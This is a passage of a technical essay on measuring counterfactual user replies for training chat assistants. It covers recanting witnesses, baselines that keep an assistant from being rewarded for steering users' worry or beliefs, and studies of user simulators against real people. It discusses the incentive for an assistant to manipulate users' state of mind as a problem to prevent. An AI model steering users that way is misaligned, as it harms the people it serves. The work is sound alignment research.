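A quantity is *identifiable* from experiments if the results of all possible experiments would be enough to work it out. Avin and colleagues found a graphical test for path-specific effects. Let $X$ be the action and $Y$ the outcome, and suppose the analyst has blocked some of the arrows between them. The effect is not identifiable if there is a variable $W$ such that:

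- an unblocked path runs from $X$ to $W$;
- an unblocked path runs from $W$ to $Y$;
- a blocked path also runs from $W$ to $Y$.

$W$ is called a *recanting witness* because it must behave as if the real action had happened along one path and as if the reference action had happened along the other. The effect is identifiable if there is no such variable and no hidden factor influences two of the variables in the graph.

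The paper's example is AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics, and patients take painkillers for the headaches. The effect AZT would have on survival if antibiotic use stayed at its level without AZT cannot be estimated, because pneumonia is a recanting witness. It must take its value with AZT when it affects survival directly, but its value without AZT when it determines antibiotic use. The corresponding effect for painkillers can be estimated, because in this model headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

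Farquhar and colleagues cite this result but write that the effect is not identifiable if and only if there is *no* such variable, when the original condition is that one exists. The error looks like a slip, since they go on to name such a variable in their own graph, and their conclusion that path-specific effects over several steps are not identifiable agrees with the original theorem.

In a chat, the user's reply is a recanting witness. When the user needs a late-night pharmacy, the assistant's question about the city affects the reply, and the reply affects the score because the assistant uses it to choose a pharmacy. The objective counts both of these effects, but it blocks another path, in which the reply affects what the assistant writes next and so the user's later state of mind. The reply therefore has to be the name of a city for choosing the pharmacy, but the "thanks" that would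 have followed the baseline policy's guess for working out the user's later mood. The developer needs to know how these two replies are related in the same person, which the trial with openings A and B could not show.

This problem does not arise in very short chats. In the two-message home-security example, the only blocked arrow runs from the opening to the user's worry, so nothing later has to take two values. The developer can measure what share of users are worried after the baseline opening and how calm and worried users rate each pair of messages, then weight the ratings by the share of users in each group. For the alarming opening followed by the package, this gives (0.9 × 0.75) + (0.1 × 1.35) = 0.81, as in the earlier table. The method fails if a hidden factor, such as an anxious temperament, affects both the worry and the ratings.

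There are a few ways around the theorem. Avin and colleagues mention that some special models, such as linear ones, remain identifiable despite a recanting witness. In a linear model, each variable is a weighted sum of its causes, and conversations are unlikely to be that simple. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) avoids counterfactuals and studies causal paths using only trials that researchers could run. Its answers closely match the counterfactual ones except where there is a recanting witness, so it offers the least help with long chats.

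The remaining option is to replace the person with a program, which can restart from the same point as often as the developer likes. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) describes an experiment that did this. The experimenters prepared a correct and an incorrect version of the assistant's answer at one turn of a conversation. They tried all four combinations of which version went into the assistant's memory and which went to the program that generates the user's next question. They then let all four conversations continue, whereas a real user could have taken part in only one.

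Farquhar and colleagues point out that in a simulated environment, a developer can assume what the theorem requires. But a user simulator built on a language model may have no separate variable for trust or worry that the developer could hold fixed. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), an audit of such simulators, does not claim to have measured a natural path-specific effect, because the traits that carry the effect are hidden inside the model.

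### Estimating a distribution instead

The approximations that Farquhar and colleagues propose don't require any one person's counterfactual. For a policy baseline, they draw the delicate state from

$$p_{\bar\pi}(Z_{t+n}\mid s_t, z_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the present situation, $z_t$ is the user's present state, and $\bar\pi$ is the baseline policy, which takes over for the next $n$ steps. The developer needs to know how often users in this position would be worried, but not whether this particular user would be.

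Experiments can provide that information. As *A Primer on Causal Analysis* (2018) explains, researchers can't observe both of a person's possible outcomes, but they can learn the distribution of outcomes under each treatment. A developer could let the baseline policy handle a small random share of live conversations and ask those users how worried they are. In the home-security example, the developer only needs to know whether the share of worried users is above or below 44%. If the true share is 10%, a survey of just 20 users would put it on the wrong side of 44% less than once in 10,000 surveys.

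A distribution loses some information about individuals. In the example of the anxious users who write hurriedly, drawing the imagined worry at random can assign it to the wrong people. The developer can partly correct this by estimating a separate distribution for each kind of user, based on what they wrote before the branch point.

As with any badly chosen baseline, mistakes in the estimate make the assistant less helpful but don't reward it for steering, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the message being scored.

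The harder problem is finding enough users in the same position. Many people open a chat by asking about locks, but by turn 10 almost nobody else has had the same nine exchanges as a given user. The developer then needs a model that generalises from other conversations, usually a user simulator.

### Simulators that absorb the logged assistant's behaviour

*Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi et al., 2026) identifies an error in a common way of training these simulators. Researchers collect conversations between real users and an assistant, and have a language model read each whole conversation and label the user, for example as "easily frustrated". They then train the simulator to write the user's messages given that label. But if the assistant in the conversation was unhelpful, it may have caused the frustration, so the label describes the assistant as well as the user.

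Their simplest example is a shopping assistant that can recommend either of two items. Users buy one item 80% of the time when it is recommended, and the other 20%. The logged assistant recommended each equally often, so half of its conversations ended in a purchase. A new assistant always recommends the better item, so its true success rate is 80%. The simulator first samples whether the conversation will end in a purchase, using the rate in the logs, and then generates messages to match. Its estimate of the new assistant's success rate is therefore 50%.

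The same error could distort a baseline. If the logged assistant frightened most of its home-security users, a simulator trained with labels from those logs may produce mostly worried users even when the baseline policy speaks plainly. The error is worse if the developer labels the user from the conversation being scored, because the label then depends on the assistant's messages and can restore the control incentive.

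Tennenholtz and colleagues also prove that the problem grows with the length of the conversation. At each turn, let $\rho_t$ be the probability that a real user with the given label would write a certain message to the new assistant, divided by the probability that the simulator would write it. Multiplying these ratios over $T$ turns gives a weight that shows how badly the simulator misjudges the whole conversation. The weight averages 1. If each ratio has a variance of at least $\eta$, the average squared weight grows by a factor of at least $1+\eta$ per turn, so the variance of the weight is at least

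$$(1+\eta)^T - 1.$$

With $\eta$ = 0.1, the variance of the weights is 0.6 after 5 turns and 5.7 after 20. If a developer used these weights to correct the simulated conversations, a few conversations would dominate the result. By a common rule of thumb, 1,000 conversations whose weights have a variance of 5.7 provide only as much information as about 150 equally weighted ones.

The bound applies only to simulators whose labels depend on what the assistant did. A simulator without labels avoids this bias, although the developer then has no way to tell it what kind of user to imitate. Tennenholtz and colleagues propose three remedies that keep some control:

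- use only traits that were fixed before the conversation began;
- describe the user's state afresh at each turn, based only on the conversation so far;
- tell the simulator which assistant it is talking to, for example by showing it that assistant's instructions.

They tested the second and third remedies in conversations about buying shoes. They trained simulators on people's conversations with nine assistants with different styles, then paired the simulators with four new assistants. The table shows how much the total length of the simulated user's messages varied, relative to the variation among real users.

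| Simulator | Two-turn conversations | Six turns or more |
|---|---|---|
| Label from the whole conversation | 1.76 | 7.19 |
| Label from the whole conversation, told about the assistant | 1.28 | 2.14 |
| State described at each turn | 1.14 | 1.44 |
| State described at each turn, told about the assistant | 1.03 | 1.07 |

Message length is only a stand-in for the weights in the theorem, and a simulator could match it while getting users' beliefs wrong. The results are also weaker on WildChat, a large public collection of ChatGPT conversations. With a description of the user's state at each turn, simulated conversations averaged 4.8 turns, close to the 4.3 of real conversations, while those from a simulator with whole-conversation labels averaged 7.4. But real users refined their requests step by step in 48% of conversations, compared with 30% for the improved simulator and 29% for the standard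 one.

A further test comes closer to what a baseline calculation requires. Simulated shoppers labelled "ends frustrated" became frustrated in 75–78% of conversations, whichever of the four unfamiliar assistants they met, compared with only 8–13% for real shoppers. Tennenholtz and colleagues then gave the simulated shoppers a starting mood and an average rule for how their patience changes. Frustration fell to 10–17%, within five percentage points of the human rate for each assistant. With a rule for impatient shoppers, it ranged from 10% with an empathetic assistant to 39% with a dry, long-winded one. An imagined user likewise needs a fixed starting point and room to react differently to the baseline policy and the new assistant.

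### Replies to drafts the user never saw

One recent training method already uses counterfactual replies. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant to write a draft, predict how the user would reply, and revise the draft until it expected the user to be satisfied. To teach it to predict well, they needed to know how the user would have replied to every draft, including those the assistant discarded.

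A simulated user, played by the language model Qwen3-32B, wrote these replies after the conversation had ended. Its prompt contained the conversation up to that point, the user's hidden goals, the discarded draft, any earlier drafts from the same turn, and the assistant's predictions about those earlier drafts. It therefore replied as someone who had read all of these drafts, and that reply may differ from the reply of someone who saw only one.

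Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, the method improved the assistant's accuracy on collaborative maths problems from 74.1% to 79.6%. Training the assistant to predict replies also reduced the number of messages the user sent by 8% in coding tasks and 17% in writing tasks. These results suggest that generating many counterfactual replies during training is practical, at least one turn ahead. They don't show that the replies are realistic, because the same simulator supplied both the conversations and the replies, and no real person said how they would have answered a discarded draft.

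### Replaying conversations with real people

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with people in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. Participants discussed a claim, such as "Social media are making people stupid", with GPT-5, which argued against their initial view. They rated their belief in the claim before the conversation, after each of GPT-5's messages and at the end.

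The experimenters then built a simulated user with explicit beliefs. A small network stores the probabilities that the user accepts the claim and a few related beliefs. Each argument in a message raises or lowers some of these probabilities, and a language model then writes a reply that fits them. For comparison, they also had two other language models play the user, an ordinary one and one that could read a description of the network.

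To test the simulators, they replayed conversations from 76 people who had discussed the same claim and reported their related beliefs. They started each simulator with one person's beliefs and compared its final beliefs with those of another person who had started in a similar position. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.143 for the belief network and 0.145 for both the model with the description and the ordinary model. When they used a real person's results as the prediction, the error was 0.151.

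Moore and colleagues call this a pilot signal, since the gaps are small and the data cover one claim. The human figure is perhaps the most informative, because it shows how much people with similar starting beliefs still differ after talking to the same persuader. A developer who knows only a user's starting beliefs can't expect to predict the later ones very precisely.

The simulators differed much more when the persuader was bad. Moore and colleagues had a program repeat one sentence saying that the claim was true or that it was false. The repeated sentence changed the beliefs of both language-model users more than GPT-5's arguments did, but changed the belief network's less. In one case, it moved the ordinary model's belief by 0.89, while GPT-5's arguments moved it by 0.003. Among six persuaders, the repeated sentence ranked first or second with the language-model users and last with the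 belief network.

These errors could affect the choice of baseline, because if a developer uses an ordinary language model as the imagined user, a baseline policy that says almost nothing may appear to change people's minds. A belief network would also make it easier to hold a belief at its baseline value while the user answers the real message, because the belief is a number the developer can set. But each claim needs its own network, and Moore and colleagues doubt that this is practical at scale.

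### How closely simulated users resemble real ones

A simulated user should react to what a message says and ignore trivial differences in wording. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance*, tested this with 1,821 Reddit discussions about AI models. They had a language model predict whether a user would be negative, neutral or positive about an AI model, then edited the last message the user was answering and repeated the prediction. Before the edit, the predictions matched the label a language model gave the user's actual comment in 77.6% of cases.

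Paraphrasing the message lowered the average predicted attitude by 4.0%, while adding arguments raised it by 44.8% and replacing the message with a meme raised it by 49.3%. These percentages make the effects look larger than they are, because the starting average was only 0.18 on a scale from −1 to 1, and adding arguments raised it by 0.08. The small effect of paraphrasing is reassuring, but the study includes no human reactions to the edited messages, and its authors caution that it doesn't show how real opinions would change.

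Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough recent comparison of simulated users with real ones, in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks, and gave the same tasks to 31 simulators. They scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely its behaviour, success rate and ratings matched those of the people. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

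The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their information at the start, were rarely unsure, and adapted without complaint when the assistant made a mistake. They also rated the assistant too highly. If real users are less forgiving, a simulated user will be too satisfied after talking to a clumsy baseline policy, and the new assistant will learn to write for someone more patient than its real users.

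The score also compares groups, not individuals, so a simulator could reach 100 by producing the right mix of polite and angry customers without predicting which customers would be angry. That may be enough to estimate the distribution of replies, but it wouldn't provide one person's counterfactual reply.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, judged user simulators by the quality of the assistants trained with them. They trained copies of a small assistant with different simulators, then had 283 people compare the assistants. An assistant trained with a language model instructed to play a user did no better than the untrained one, winning 51% of comparisons. An assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages in WildChat won 58%.

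This result seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' ranking, in which models specially trained to imitate users did worse than the best general-purpose models. The tasks may explain the difference, since Suh and colleagues studied open-ended chat and found the largest benefits in creative writing and role-play. A developer should therefore test a simulator on the kind of conversation in which the baseline will be used. Neither study tested whether a simulator correctly predicts how the same user would reply to a different message from the assistant.

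### The data available for each baseline

The baselines differ in how much real evidence a developer could use to build or check a simulator.

| Baseline | Available evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed default model | Large logs of user replies | Conversations that another assistant began |
| Human helper | Small sets of transcripts | Users who believe they are talking to a chatbot |
| Earlier user state | One measurement per user | Later replies from a user still in that state |
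| Silent assistant | Surveys of people who had no such chat | Almost any reply at all |

A default model has by far the most data on user replies. WildChat's first release contains conversations with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. Those models are now too old to be attractive baselines, but a company that freezes its own recent model has logs of its users' replies. Logs from one assistant can also help predict replies to another, because users respond to the messages they read, whichever model wrote them. Logs are most useful when the imagined conversation branches off before the first message. If it branches off at turn 10, the developer needs to know how users react when the frozen model takes over from the new assistant, and ordinary logs contain no such conversations. The random handovers described above would produce them, with little added risk if the public has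 already used the frozen model.

Transcripts of human helpers are scarce, but here too a developer could hand over randomly chosen chats, this time to paid helpers who reply through the chat window. Users would have to keep believing that a machine was writing, so the developer would be deceiving them about who was reading their messages.

Measuring a user's earlier state takes only one rating, such as the one from 0 to 100 that Moore and colleagues' participants gave before the conversation. Asking can affect people, and Moore and colleagues warn that repeated questions may encourage participants to stick to their answers. The rating doesn't show what the user would have written at turn 10 if their state had never changed. Only a simulator can supply those replies, and they can't be checked against real users, because no real user's state stays fixed for that long.

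There is almost no data on what users would type if the assistant stayed silent. The random-recommender experiment used simulated users, and trials in which people give up AI record how they feel afterwards, not what they would have typed. Some of Moore and colleagues' participants rated their belief in one claim while discussing an unrelated topic, such as whether dogs are better than cats. This comes close to an assistant that talks without an aim, and it provides a baseline for the belief, but the participants' replies don't concern the claim. A company could look at what its users typed during service failures, when the assistant didn't answer. Most of those records would probably end after a message or two, and they wouldn't show the state of mind of the users who left.
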